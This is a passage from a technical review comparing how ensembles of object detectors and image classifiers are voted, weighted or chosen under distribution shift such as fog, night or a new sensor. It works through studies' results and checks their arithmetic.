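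The vote in the 2025 study scored 15 points below the average detector, while quorum voting in the follow-up scored only 2 points below. The 2025 study's weaker detectors may explain part of the difference. That study used DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a ResNet-50 network to process the image, while the follow-up used pretrained vision transformers with the detection stage of Faster R-CNN.

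The 2025 study also used a much stricter test for matching boxes to objects. A detector found an object only if its box had an IoU above 0.9 with the true one, so a box of the right size failed if it was shifted sideways by more than about 5% of its width. If no detector passed this test for an object, the researchers assigned it the best-fitting leftover box from any detector. The follow-up required an IoU of 0.5, which allows a shift of a third of the width. F1 scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

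Weak detectors and strict matching reduce the number of detectors counted as finding an object, and a majority rule is very sensitive to that number, as in the hypothetical example of six detectors.

The 2025 scores for the vote are also inconsistent. When accuracy means correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects, it must equal $F_1/(2-F_1)$. The scores for every other method in the results table fit this formula, apart from rounding. For the vote on the first test set, an F1 of 0.28 implies an accuracy of 16%, but the table gives 34%, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.51. If the accuracies are correct, the vote's mean F1 was about 0.3 instead of 0.2. The vote would still score below the average detector on 14 of the 15 sets, but it would beat the best detector on the other. The finding that the vote generally did worse than the average detector is therefore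 more reliable than the reported size of the gap.

### False boxes that did not count

The success of plurality in the follow-up has a weakness of its own. Before scoring, Leiva and colleagues removed every box that matched no object, which spares plurality its main cost, the false boxes that single detectors report. (An appendix describes the opposite, keeping such boxes as false positives, so there is some doubt about which procedure produced the main results.)

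F1 can be written as $2T/(B+G)$, where $T$ is the number of correct boxes, $B$ the number of boxes reported and $G$ the number of real objects. Suppose there are 100 real objects. The best detector reports 45 of them, 40 with the right class, and plurality reports 60, 51 with the right class. These invented counts give F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.64, as in the follow-up. Now suppose each of the six detectors also reports some false boxes, no two of them in the same place:

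| False boxes per detector | F1, best detector | F1, plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Five false boxes per detector for every 100 real objects would nearly erase plurality voting's lead, and ten would reverse it. The actual rate may have been low, because the detectors reported only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7. The published scores do not include this rate, which anyone deploying plurality voting needs to know.

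### Selecting a consistent set of predictions

Both studies were mainly about an alternative to voting called consistency-based abduction. Each detector first gets rules, learned from its own training data, that flag suspicious predictions. One version of the rules relies on cues a person must supply, such as whether a pedestrian's box is centered on the street. The follow-up replaced these cues with a measure of how far the detector's internal description of an object is from typical training examples of each class. A program then chooses, for each detector and class, whether to accept the predictions that the rules did not flag. For example, it might accept the fog specialist's vehicle predictions but not its pedestrian predictions. It searches for the combination that labels the most objects while keeping contradictions, such as one object labeled both vehicle and pedestrian, below a set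 limit. If an object still has two labels, it gets the one from the more confident detector.

In 2025 the exact version of this method beat the best detector on all 15 sets, with a mean F1 of 0.47 against 0.42. The faster greedy version fell below the best detector on four sets. The limit on contradictions worked best between 0.1 and 0.3, but Leiva and colleagues seem to have found that range on the test sets, so some of the gain may not carry over to new data.

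The method looked far better than voting in 2025 because the vote it was compared with performed so poorly. In the follow-up, the exact version averaged 0.632, and plurality voting, which counts votes only from the detectors that reported the object and breaks ties in favor of the most confident one, averaged 0.636. The rules and the search therefore brought no measurable benefit over a simple count. The exact version took 264 to 349 seconds per test set, and the greedy version took 2 to 20 seconds.

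Neither study includes a detector trained on all six weather conditions together, which would be the obvious alternative for anyone who has all six training sets.

### A color detector and an infrared detector

Leiva and colleagues also ran a test in which false boxes affected the score. They trained one detector on color images and another on infrared images from DroneVehicle, a set of real drone images of traffic. The test set had 250 color and 250 infrared images from different places, so half the test images were of a kind each detector had not been trained on.

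| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color detector | 0.841 | 0.514 | 0.638 |
| Infrared detector | 0.871 | 0.558 | 0.680 |
| Plurality | 0.785 | 0.588 | 0.672 |
| Quorum or strict voting | 0.962 | 0.484 | 0.644 |
| Consistent selection | 0.792 | 0.584 | 0.672 |

With two detectors, a quorum requires both to report the object. The two almost never gave the same object different classes, so the voting rules differed mainly in how they treated boxes that only one detector reported. Plurality voting kept these boxes, which raised recall and lowered precision, while quorum voting discarded them. Consistent selection had almost no contradictions to resolve, so its results were close to those of plurality voting.

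According to the table, for every 1,000 real objects, the infrared detector found 558 and reported 83 false boxes. The color detector found 514, but the infrared detector had also found 484 of these. Adding the color detector's boxes brought in 30 more objects and 78 more false boxes, so 28% of the additional boxes were correct. Because F1 equals $2T/(B+G)$, additional boxes raise it only if the share that is correct exceeds half the current F1, which is 34% here. The color detector's additional boxes fell just short of that.

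The two detectors missed largely the same objects. Their misses overlapped on 41% of the objects, compared with the 21% expected if the misses had been independent, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.79. This is surprisingly high for detectors trained on images from different sensors. If each had worked well only on its own kind of image, each would have found many objects that the other missed. Gottschalk and colleagues' digit experiment suggested that different inputs make errors less correlated, but each network in that experiment also received its own view at test time, whereas both detectors here received the same image.

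The infrared detector is the oracle best model in this test. A user could easily have picked the color detector instead, because when each detector was validated on its own type of image, the color detector had an mAP50 of 32.0% and the infrared detector 31.4%. Plurality voting scores 3.4 points higher than the color detector but does not beat the infrared detector, so it protected against choosing the weaker model without improving on the stronger one.

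### Up to five detectors in a driving simulator

In an October 2026 study, Nagao and Machida combined general-purpose detectors instead of specialists. They drove a car through a town in the driving simulator CARLA and recorded 2,000 images from the car's center camera. Of five detectors, RetinaNet had the highest mean average precision at 0.588, followed by FCOS (0.570), RT-DETR (0.530), YOLOv8n (0.522) and SSD (0.427).

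One paper proposes two measures, coverage and certainty, to describe a group of detectors before choosing a voting rule. For each image, it lists all real objects and all false boxes from any detector. A detector gets an item wrong if it misses that object or reports that false box. Coverage is the share of items that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right, both averaged over the images.

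Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Detector A finds the person and the bicycle. Detector B finds the person and reports a car that does not exist. At least one detector is right about three of these four items, namely the person, the bicycle and the car, which A correctly did not report. Coverage is therefore 0.75. Both are right only about the person, so certainty is 0.25.

Coverage is a ceiling on the share of items that any vote can get right, because no vote can correct an error that all the detectors share. Certainty is a floor, because no sensible vote overturns a unanimous correct answer. Nagao and Machida added the detectors in the order YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD:

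| Detectors | Certainty (floor) | Coverage (ceiling) | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | Boxes needed for consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.904 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.932 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.950 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.628 | 0.956 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 3 |

Mean average precision (mAP) depends on how the confidence scores rank the boxes, so the floor and ceiling do not apply to it. The four-detector ensemble has an mAP of 0.609, below its floor of 0.667, and YOLOv8n alone has an mAP of 0.522 although it is right on 80.6% of the items.

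Four detectors under the consensus rule beat RetinaNet by about 2 points, but adding SSD, the weakest detector, lowered the score to 0.559. SSD's weakness only partly explains the drop. The consensus rule requires at least half of the detectors to agree on a box, which means two out of four but three out of five, so adding a fifth detector also made the rule stricter. Under the affirmative rule, which always needs just one detector, adding SSD lowered the score by 2.5 points instead of 5. Rounding may also help explain the four-detector ensemble's high score, since consensus requires two detectors whether there are three or four.

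The 2-point gain also looks less typical beside the other combinations. Nagao and Machida tested all pairs and triples from a pool of seven detectors. Under the affirmative rule, only three of the 21 pairs and one of the 35 triples had a higher mAP than RetinaNet alone, and the largest margin was about half a point. No triple outperformed RetinaNet under the consensus rule. The triple with the highest coverage, RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, scored 0.557 by consensus, 3 points below RetinaNet. High coverage means that the detectors' boxes usually include a correct one, but the voting rule may not select it.

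It is unclear whether this is a test under distribution shift, because Nagao and Machida do not state what data the detectors were trained on. If they used the widely available versions trained on ordinary photographs, the simulated streets are a real shift. If they trained the detectors on images from the simulator, there is little or no shift. They also give no scores on source data and do not separate the results by weather, so the study shows how the combinations compare on these images but not how a change affects their performance.

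Nagao and Machida also ran YOLOv8n on images from up to five cameras mounted side by side, 30 centimeters apart. Under the affirmative rule, mAP fell from 0.522 with the center camera alone to 0.387 with all five. This drop is not evidence against using several cameras, because they scored all the boxes against the objects' positions in the center camera's image. Moving a camera 30 centimeters sideways shifts a 50-centimeter-wide pedestrian in the image by 60% of the pedestrian's width, at any distance. The IoU between the two views' boxes is then only 0.25, so a perfect detection from the second camera counts as an error. Boxes from different cameras therefore have to be converted to a common view before merging, a step that classifiers do not need.

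### Day and night specialists against one model trained on both

Pavlitska and colleagues made the comparison missing from the MDS-A studies. They trained one detector on daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of real driving scenes, another on its nighttime images, and a third on both. They tested all three on day, night, and dawn or dusk images. None of the detectors was trained on BDD100K's dawn or dusk images, so those images are a natural shift for all three.

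The ensemble merged the boxes of the two specialists after scaling their scores by each detector's relative mAP. These are the average mAP50 scores over six versions of the YOLO detector:

| | Day | Night | Dawn and dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day specialist | 55.8% | 45.6% | 54.2% |
| Night specialist | 44.6% | 50.7% | 46.3% |
| Ensemble of the two | 55.3% | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| One model trained on both | 55.8% | 53.3% | 55.4% |

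At dawn and dusk, the ensemble was 4.3 points better than the average specialist, mostly because the night specialist did poorly. The ensemble beat the day specialist by only 0.3 points, and in one of the six versions it did slightly worse. The single model trained on both sets beat the ensemble in all six versions, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, with half as many parameters and less computation per image.

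The ensemble's main strength is that it needs no information about the time of day. It was within half a point of the better specialist both by day and at night, whereas the wrong specialist scored 5 points lower at night and 11 lower by day. This is useful to a team that receives two finished detectors and can't retrain them, for instance because the training images belong to different companies. A team with access to all the images would do better to train one detector on them.

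Dawn and dusk are a mild shift, since the day specialist lost only 1.6 points there. The experiment therefore does not show how the ensemble and the jointly trained model would compare in conditions far from both day and night.

### Pairs of detectors on road scenes

The most detailed results for pairs of different detectors trained on the same images come from a bachelor's thesis, *Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection* (Bernotas, 2026). Bernotas fine-tuned five detectors on 60,000 BDD100K images and combined all ten pairs with Weighted Boxes Fusion, giving both detectors equal weight. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so this is not a test under shift. Bernotas trained each detector only once, which makes small differences unreliable.

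| mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 | Stronger detector alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12s and RT-DETR-L | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| YOLOv8s and RT-DETR-L | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| YOLOv8s and YOLOv12s | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| RT-DETR-L and Faster R-CNN | 0.299 | 0.270 |
| YOLOv8s and RetinaNet | 0.285 | 0.223 |

Only the three pairs that combined two of the three strongest detectors improved on their stronger member. The other seven pairs did worse, by as much as 6.5 points. The losses are large enough to be convincing even from single training runs, but the best pair's gain of just under one point is not. That pair also took 26.9 milliseconds per image, against 9.6 for RT-DETR-L alone.

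The thesis illustrates how fusion changes which boxes pass a confidence threshold. RT-DETR-L had a precision of 0.509 and a recall of 0.809 when only boxes scoring at least 0.25 were counted. After fusion with YOLOv12s, precision rose to 0.692 and recall fell to 0.742. Weighted Boxes Fusion halves the score of a box that only one of the two detectors reports, so such a box needs an original score of at least 0.5 to meet the threshold.

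Bernotas also tested a simpler method that averages the scores of matching boxes but keeps the position of the more confident one. It did worse than Weighted Boxes Fusion for all ten pairs, and Bernotas concludes that averaging the positions helps. That may be right, but the simpler method also left the scores of boxes that only one detector reported unchanged, and some of the difference could come from that.

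The thesis's results for single detectors show why fusion might help under shift, because the better detector changed with the conditions. RT-DETR-L led YOLOv12s by day (0.314 to 0.295), the two were practically equal at night (0.268 and 0.270), and YOLOv12s led in rain (0.295 to 0.281). A user who chose RT-DETR-L for its overall score would have had the weaker of the two in rain. The thesis does not break down results for the fused pairs by weather or time of day, so it does not show whether fusion makes up for this.

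*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) reports a clearer reversal in detector rankings. Of three detectors, YOLO11s had the highest score on clear images. But in moderate fog and very low light combined, its F1 was 0.643, compared with 0.663 for Faster R-CNN and 0.667 for RT-DETR-L, and it was the only one to miss the required score. Weather also affected the detectors so differently that using one detector's measurements to predict another's scores in untested conditions raised the error from 0.95% to 34.5%. Differences like these are necessary for a useful combination, but they do not show that a fixed merging rule can exploit them.

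Detectors can also differ greatly in how well they transfer to a new kind of scene. *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Reda, El sheimy and Moussa, 2026) tested YOLO11-L and RT-DETR-L, both trained on COCO's everyday photographs, on KITTI's driving scenes without further training. Their scores on COCO were close, at 55.0 and 53.0 mAP, but on KITTI YOLO11-L scored 51.3 and RT-DETR-L only 34.3. This 17-point gap could not have been predicted from the COCO scores, and merging the two with equal weights would have combined a good detector with one that had largely failed.

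Reda and colleagues did not merge the boxes. They trained a small classifier to choose one of the two detectors for each image from its brightness, blur, information content and density of edges. They tested it on three sets of KITTI images that they had degraded artificially with noise, blur and changes in lighting. When RT-DETR-L had trained on KITTI for 100 epochs and YOLO11-L had not trained on it at all, choosing per image gave these results:

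| mAP on degraded KITTI images | RT-DETR-L, fine-tuned | YOLO11-L, not fine-tuned | One detector chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 61.1 | 49.1 | 63.0 |
| Set 2 | 51.8 | 44.9 | 54.1 |
| Set 3 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

Even a detector that was 7 to 12 points worse overall was apparently better on enough images to be useful. The table of combinations omits the pair that a user would be most likely to deploy, with both detectors fine-tuned for 100 epochs, which scored 61.1 and 60.4 on the first set. The experiment also doesn't test whether choosing a detector works better than fusing the boxes, because it has no merged ensemble for comparison.

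### Cameras and lidar in fog

A second type of sensor gives an ensemble information that no additional camera model can extract from the same picture. In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) combined a camera detector with a detector for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They tested pedestrian detection on KITTI images and lidar data, adding synthetic fog to both with visibility of 30, 50 or 75 meters.

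One way to combine two pedestrian detectors starts from Bayes' rule, as does Chen and colleagues' combination of color and thermal cameras. For each detector, the method compares how often a given score occurs where there is a pedestrian and where there is none. The ratio of these frequencies measures how strongly the score indicates a pedestrian, and multiplying the two detectors' ratios combines their evidence. But ratios measured in clear weather may be wrong in fog. If fog makes a lidar detector give high scores to empty places, a high score is no longer strong evidence, but a rule with fixed ratios still treats it as such.

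Venkatachalam and colleagues therefore trained a network to correct each sensor's ratio using the part of the image around the object. This raised average precision to 56%, a relative improvement of 14% over fusion methods that do not adapt, which implies that those methods reached about 49%. The gain measures the benefit of adapting the weights. Measuring the benefit of combining the two sensors would require a comparison with the camera alone and the lidar alone.

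Their fog is artificial because real foggy scenes are hard to label reliably for three-dimensional detection. Test sets of real fog also tend to be small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 101 images in one of them, Foggy Driving. Only 13 of the 10,000 test images in Bernotas's thesis were foggy. On those 13, RT-DETR-L scored 5.7 points below its overall result, while RetinaNet scored 1.8 points above its own. RetinaNet's higher score is more likely to be due to chance than to better detection in fog.

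Night is much easier to test, since almost 40% of Bernotas's test images were taken at night. Single detectors can also fail badly in the dark. When Mahin and colleagues tested detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes, the largest drop in performance, 62.9%, was at night. Pavlitska and colleagues' day specialists lost 18% on average at night, and merging their boxes with those of a night specialist recovered about half of it.

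## Choosing or weighting models when the shift hurts some more than others

A team with several trained models can keep one, combine them all equally, drop some, or give them unequal weights. One formula covers all four options. In a weighted vote, member $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the ensemble returns

$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y^{(i)} = k], \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

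Weighted probability averaging replaces the vote with $p_k^{(i)}$. Setting every weight to $1/M$ combines all members equally, a weight of 0 drops a member, and a weight of 1 uses only that member. Choosing the weights is difficult for a team with only source data because it doesn't yet know which members the shift will hurt.

### Models that look equally good on source data

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out source data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger pretrained network, 30 times from the same starting point. They tested all 80 on the most severe level of several corruptions and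 on ObjectNet. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets:

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

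The accuracies of the 50 ResNet-50 networks varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If those accuracies follow a bell curve, the worst network would be right on about 14% of the pixelated images and the best on about 25%. Source accuracy would not have helped a user choose between them, because its correlation with accuracy on each corruption was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy on one corruption did not predict accuracy on another either, so a test on blurred images is a poor way to choose a network for pixelated ones.

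Combining all the networks equally reduces the risk of relying on an unlucky choice. Two users who each average ten of these networks should get more similar results than two users who each pick one. This is an inference, because D'Amour and colleagues reported the accuracies of individual networks and did not combine their outputs. More consistent results are not necessarily better, however. When members are right on only a fifth of the images, a vote helps only if their wrong answers are spread across different labels.

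Ensembling also protects only against differences between networks. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 points to pixelation, and no seed avoided most of that loss. On ObjectNet, a ResNet-50 two standard deviations below the mean is only 0.4 points worse than average, so there is little bad luck to protect against. Any worthwhile gain there has to come from the ensemble beating its average member.

There seems to be room for such a gain. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. The ratio of disagreement to average error was 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet, and for BiT it was 0.46 and 0.53. Disagreement therefore grew slightly faster than error, which slightly raised the upper bound that Theisen and colleagues proved for the relative benefit of voting, though the actual benefit need not get any closer to that bound.

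The same problem occurs in medical imaging. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks with different seeds to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' scores varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

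### How a source-fitted weight misleads

To fit weights, a team usually sets aside some labelled source images and gives more weight to members that do well on them. It can make the weights proportional to accuracy, or choose the weights that minimise a loss such as the Brier score. If there are two equally common classes, members err independently, and each member has the same error rate on both classes, then by Bayes' rule the best weights for a vote are proportional to $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, where $p_i$ is member $i$'s accuracy.

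Suppose model A has an accuracy of 98% on source data, and models B and C have 85%. This rule gives A a weight of 0.53 and the others about 0.24 each. Then a shift hurts A far more than B and C:

| | Source data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 55% |
| Models B and C | 85% each | 80% each |
| Equal vote | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| Vote with source-fitted weights | 98.0% | 55.0% |

The weights suited the source data, where they raised the score by 0.8 points over an equal vote. Under shift they lowered it by 26.6 points, because A has more than half of the weight and so its vote alone determines the result for every image.

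With three members, a weighted vote has few options between these extremes. If no member has more than half of the weight, any two that agree outvote the third, so the weights matter only when all three choose different classes. Weights proportional to accuracy would be 0.37, 0.32 and 0.32 here, which gives the same answers as an equal vote.

The 2026 brain-tumour comparison is a real case of a source-fitted average that relied too heavily on one model hurt by the shift.

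### Traffic signs under attack

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compares four rules for combining three traffic sign classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0). It tests them only under adversarial perturbations, computed with two standard methods, FGSM and PGD. It does not test fog, darkness, dirt, a new camera or another country's signs, so its results are only weak evidence about natural shifts.

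Gao and colleagues weighted each model by how dangerous its mistakes are. They gave each possible confusion between two signs a severity score of 0, 1 or 10. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for 80 km/h scores 10. A model's risk is its average severity over a set of held-out, unperturbed images, counting correct answers as 0, and its weight is inversely proportional to that risk. The resulting weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. The three accuracies were between 94% and 99%, so weights proportional to accuracy would have been almost equal.

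They then tested the rules on a fresh split of the data, with these results for the weaker of the two PGD attacks:

| | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, PGD attack | Most dangerous errors, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 46.90% | 539 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.16% | 60.74% | 62 |
| Probability averaging | 98.34% | 61.85% | 66 |
| Weighted probability averaging | 98.35% | 62.20% | 48 |

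Gao and colleagues emphasise the weighted vote's large gain over AlexNet, the weakest of the three models. EfficientNetB0 is a fairer comparison, but it has more than half of the weight, so the vote should always give its answer. The table's results for the vote therefore seem to be EfficientNetB0's results as well. On the original images, the two have identical accuracy, safety scores and error counts.

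On that reading, EfficientNetB0 alone classified 60.74% of the attacked images correctly, and weighted probability averaging improved on it by about 1.5 points. The paper reports a lower accuracy for EfficientNetB0 under this attack, 55.47%, but probably on different images. Its single-model tests seem to use images perturbed against each model in turn, while the ensembles were probably tested on images perturbed against AlexNet. Strengthening the attack lowered AlexNet's accuracy by another 5 points and left the ensembles' almost unchanged, which fits this explanation.

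The weights made little difference to accuracy. Weighted probability averaging beat the unweighted version by 0.35 points, or about 22 of some 6,300 images. The majority vote, however, made 338 dangerous errors, five times as many as probability averaging, at almost the same accuracy. Many of these errors probably occurred because the vote fell back on AlexNet, the least reliable model, when all three disagreed.

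### Two studies from outside perception

The next two studies did not use images, so they show how weighting can fail or succeed in principle but do not measure its effect on perception models.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, combined five models that predict numbers from tables of data. One method they tested gives each model a weight proportional to $1/\hat\sigma_i^2(x)$, where $\hat\sigma_i^2(x)$ is the model's squared error near input $x$, as estimated from source data. On California house prices, with source data from the south of the state and shifted data from the north, these weights raised the mean squared error by about 50% compared with equal averaging.

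The method depends on the estimated errors staying in the right order. Suppose two unbiased models have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 4 on source data. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted average has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for an equal average. If a shift swaps the two models' variances, the weighted average's error variance rises to 2.6, while the equal average's stays at 1.25. Equal weighting is less accurate on source data, but its error variance doesn't depend on which model is better.

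Weights fitted on source data can do better if the fitting allows for a shift. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, prepare the weights for changes in class frequency. They set a target $\tau$ for the ensemble's Brier score on source data and look for the weights $w$ that allow the smallest $\kappa$ in

$$R(w, q) \;\le\; \tau + \kappa\, D(q \,\|\, q_0) \qquad \text{for every class mix } q .$$

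Here $R(w,q)$ is the ensemble's expected Brier score when the class frequencies are $q$. The source frequencies are $q_0$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how much the two differ. A small $\kappa$ means that the score worsens slowly as the class frequencies move away from the source.

They tested the method on text, with eight language models. In the most severe test, all the examples came from the class that the models found hardest:

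| | SST-5, film reviews | TREC, types of question |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25.1% | 61.7% |
| Weights proportional to accuracy | 24.5% | 62.1% |
| Majority vote | 25.3% | 60.8% |
| Robust weights | 36.3% | 72.0% |

The gains of about 10 points over equal weights are large, but they come from a test in which only one class occurs. Any change that makes the ensemble choose that class more often raises accuracy, and a program that always chose it would score 100%. Averaged over all levels of shift, the robust weights scored 40.3% on SST-5 and 74.1% on TREC, compared with 39.9% and 71.3% for the best single model.

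The method also assumes that each class looks the same and only its frequency changes, as in the pneumonia example of Lipton and colleagues. Fog changes what the classes look like, so the error rates that the method measures for each class on source data would be wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Unlabelled images from the new conditions are often easy to collect. A user can't measure a model's accuracy on them directly, but can count how often two models give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that this count can often be used to estimate accuracy.

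Their method builds on the line that relates source accuracy to shifted accuracy across many models. On a probit scale, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}) + b .$$

Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement of pairs of neural networks in the same way. When accuracy followed a line, agreement followed one with nearly the same $a$ and $b$. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy.

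For example, suppose the three pairs among three networks agree on 90%, 87% and 85% of source images and on 76.6%, 72.6% and 70.2% of shifted images. The fitted line has $a \approx 0.8$ and $b \approx -0.3$. A network with 92% source accuracy then has an estimated shifted accuracy of 79.5%.

On eight shifts where the line held, a refined version of the method was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on average, compared with 2.6 to 9.0 points for raw agreement used as the estimate. On two others, tissue slides from new hospitals and photographs from new camera traps, the refined method was off by about 5 points. The agreement between pairs of models did not follow a clear line on those two shifts, and a user could have seen that warning without labels.

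These tests used at least 50 networks per shift, but a team with five networks has only ten pairs to fit. Baek and colleagues found that snapshots saved during a single training run can provide more pairs. With these snapshots, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

The basic version of the method can't show which member the shift has hurt most. It applies the same rising line to every model, so the model with the highest source accuracy always gets the highest estimate. A user can learn from it roughly how much accuracy is left and whether source accuracy is still a reasonable guide. Even a line that fits well can miss the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found, because networks within a tenth of a point of each other on source data can lie well above or below it.

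The refined version also uses each pair's agreement on the shifted images, so a model that has unusually low agreement with the others gets a lower estimate. This can catch a model that fails when the others don't. But if five classifiers fail in fog in the same way and a sixth was trained on fog, the sixth agrees least with the rest and gets the lowest estimate.

Shared mistakes are the other danger. If every network calls a boat on a trailer a truck, the networks agree perfectly on those images but are wrong about all of them. The mathematics doesn't rule this out. The match between the two lines is a pattern observed in neural networks, and Baek and colleagues did not find it in other kinds of model, such as random forests.

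*ODP-Bench* (2025) is a more recent test of agreement as an estimate of accuracy. The original argument for this estimate required the ensemble to be calibrated, but it was not on two shifted datasets. Agreement still ranked performance well, with rank correlations of 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, and 0.926 on ImageNet-R. Even when the ranking is good, the estimated accuracy can be far off.

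### Weights from consensus between detectors

Valle Salgado, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus Focus for Object Detection and Minority Classes*, use unlabelled target images to weight detectors. They merge the boxes of a set of detectors $S$ with Weighted Boxes Fusion and compute the set's consensus quality,

$$Q(S) = \sum_{b} n_b\,p_b ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of detectors that support the fused box $b$ and $p_b$ is its score. A detector's contribution is the quality lost by removing it, $Q(S) - Q(S \setminus \{i\})$. Its weight is proportional to this contribution times the number of images it was trained on.

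A hypothetical image shows how this can go wrong. Detectors A and B report the same false pedestrian, each with a score of 0.8, and only C reports the real one, with a score of 0.9. Under the standard fusion rule, the false box has a fused score of 0.53 with two supporters, and the real box has 0.30 with one. The consensus quality is therefore 1.37. Removing either A or B lowers it to 0.85, but removing C raises it to 1.60, so C has a negative contribution even though it is the only detector that found the pedestrian.

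The experimental evidence for the method is thin. Valle Salgado and colleagues trained on synthetic driving scenes and tested on others, and their target set came from the same simulator as one of the training sets. At the lowest confidence threshold, their method had an mAP50 of 0.430, compared with 0.435 for Weighted Boxes Fusion with equal weights and 0.434 for NMS. At a slightly higher threshold, it had 0.425, compared with 0.421 for Weighted Boxes Fusion. It also took about three times as long as NMS.

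### When to drop a member

A weak member can still improve an average if its errors differ enough from those of the others. For two classifiers with Brier scores $B_1$ and $B_2$, where $B_1$ is the better (lower) one, the equal average has the score

$$\tfrac14\bigl(B_1 + B_2 + 2c\sqrt{B_1 B_2}\bigr),$$

where $c$ measures how similar their errors are. It is 1 if the errors always point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated on average. Averaging beats the better classifier alone if this score is below $B_1$. With $c = 0$, the weaker classifier's Brier score can be up to 3 times the better one's. With $c = 0.5$ the limit is 1.7 times, and with $c = 0.8$ it is only 1.2 times.

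A shift can push a useful member over this limit. Suppose $c$ is 0.8 and the two classifiers score 0.20 and 0.22 on source data. Averaging them gives a score of 0.189, so including the weaker classifier helps. If their scores rise to 0.40 and 0.60 under shift, averaging gives 0.446, which is worse than the better classifier's 0.40.

Dropping members for low source scores is risky, because a model that does badly on clear images may be the only one that works in fog. Keeping every member can also hurt. In the driving simulator, adding a weak fifth detector lowered the ensemble's score. Removing a detector may also change how many of the others must agree on a box, so the user has to test the smaller ensemble as a whole.

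### What a small labelled sample adds

The most direct way to find out which members the shift has hurt is to label images from the new conditions. Suppose exactly one of two classifiers is right on 20% of the images. Detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy at about two standard errors takes about 76 labeled images, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 316. A small sample can show that a member's accuracy has collapsed, but it can't rank members that are nearly equal.

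The user only has to label the images on which the two classifiers disagree. When they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on a quarter of the 316 images, the user needs about 80 labels.

Fitting weights takes more data than spotting a failure. Zhou and Lin measured this in a simulation in which different models stayed accurate in different regions of the input space. With 64 labelled examples, weights that varied by region brought almost no gain over fixed weights. The gain was modest with 128 examples and substantial with 256. Across 12 real shifts, the amount of disagreement between models did not predict the gain from such weights (rank correlation 0.02).

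Zhou and Lin also set labels aside to check the result. In their tests on real data, they fitted fixed weights and six more flexible combinations on 215 labelled target examples and compared them on 92 others. They used a flexible combination only if

$$\bar d - 2.42\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{92}} > 0 ,$$

where $\bar d$ is its average improvement over the fixed weights and $s$ is the standard deviation of that improvement. The factor 2.42 allows for having tried six candidates.

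On four new datasets, with three runs each, the check kept the fixed weights in ten of twelve runs. In the other two, the flexible combination reduced the error by 11% and 16%. Without the check, 40 of the 72 combinations tried would have increased the error, and one would have made it 30 times as large. These results are also from tabular data, but the check takes little effort and would work just as well for image models.

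### Measurements for choosing an option

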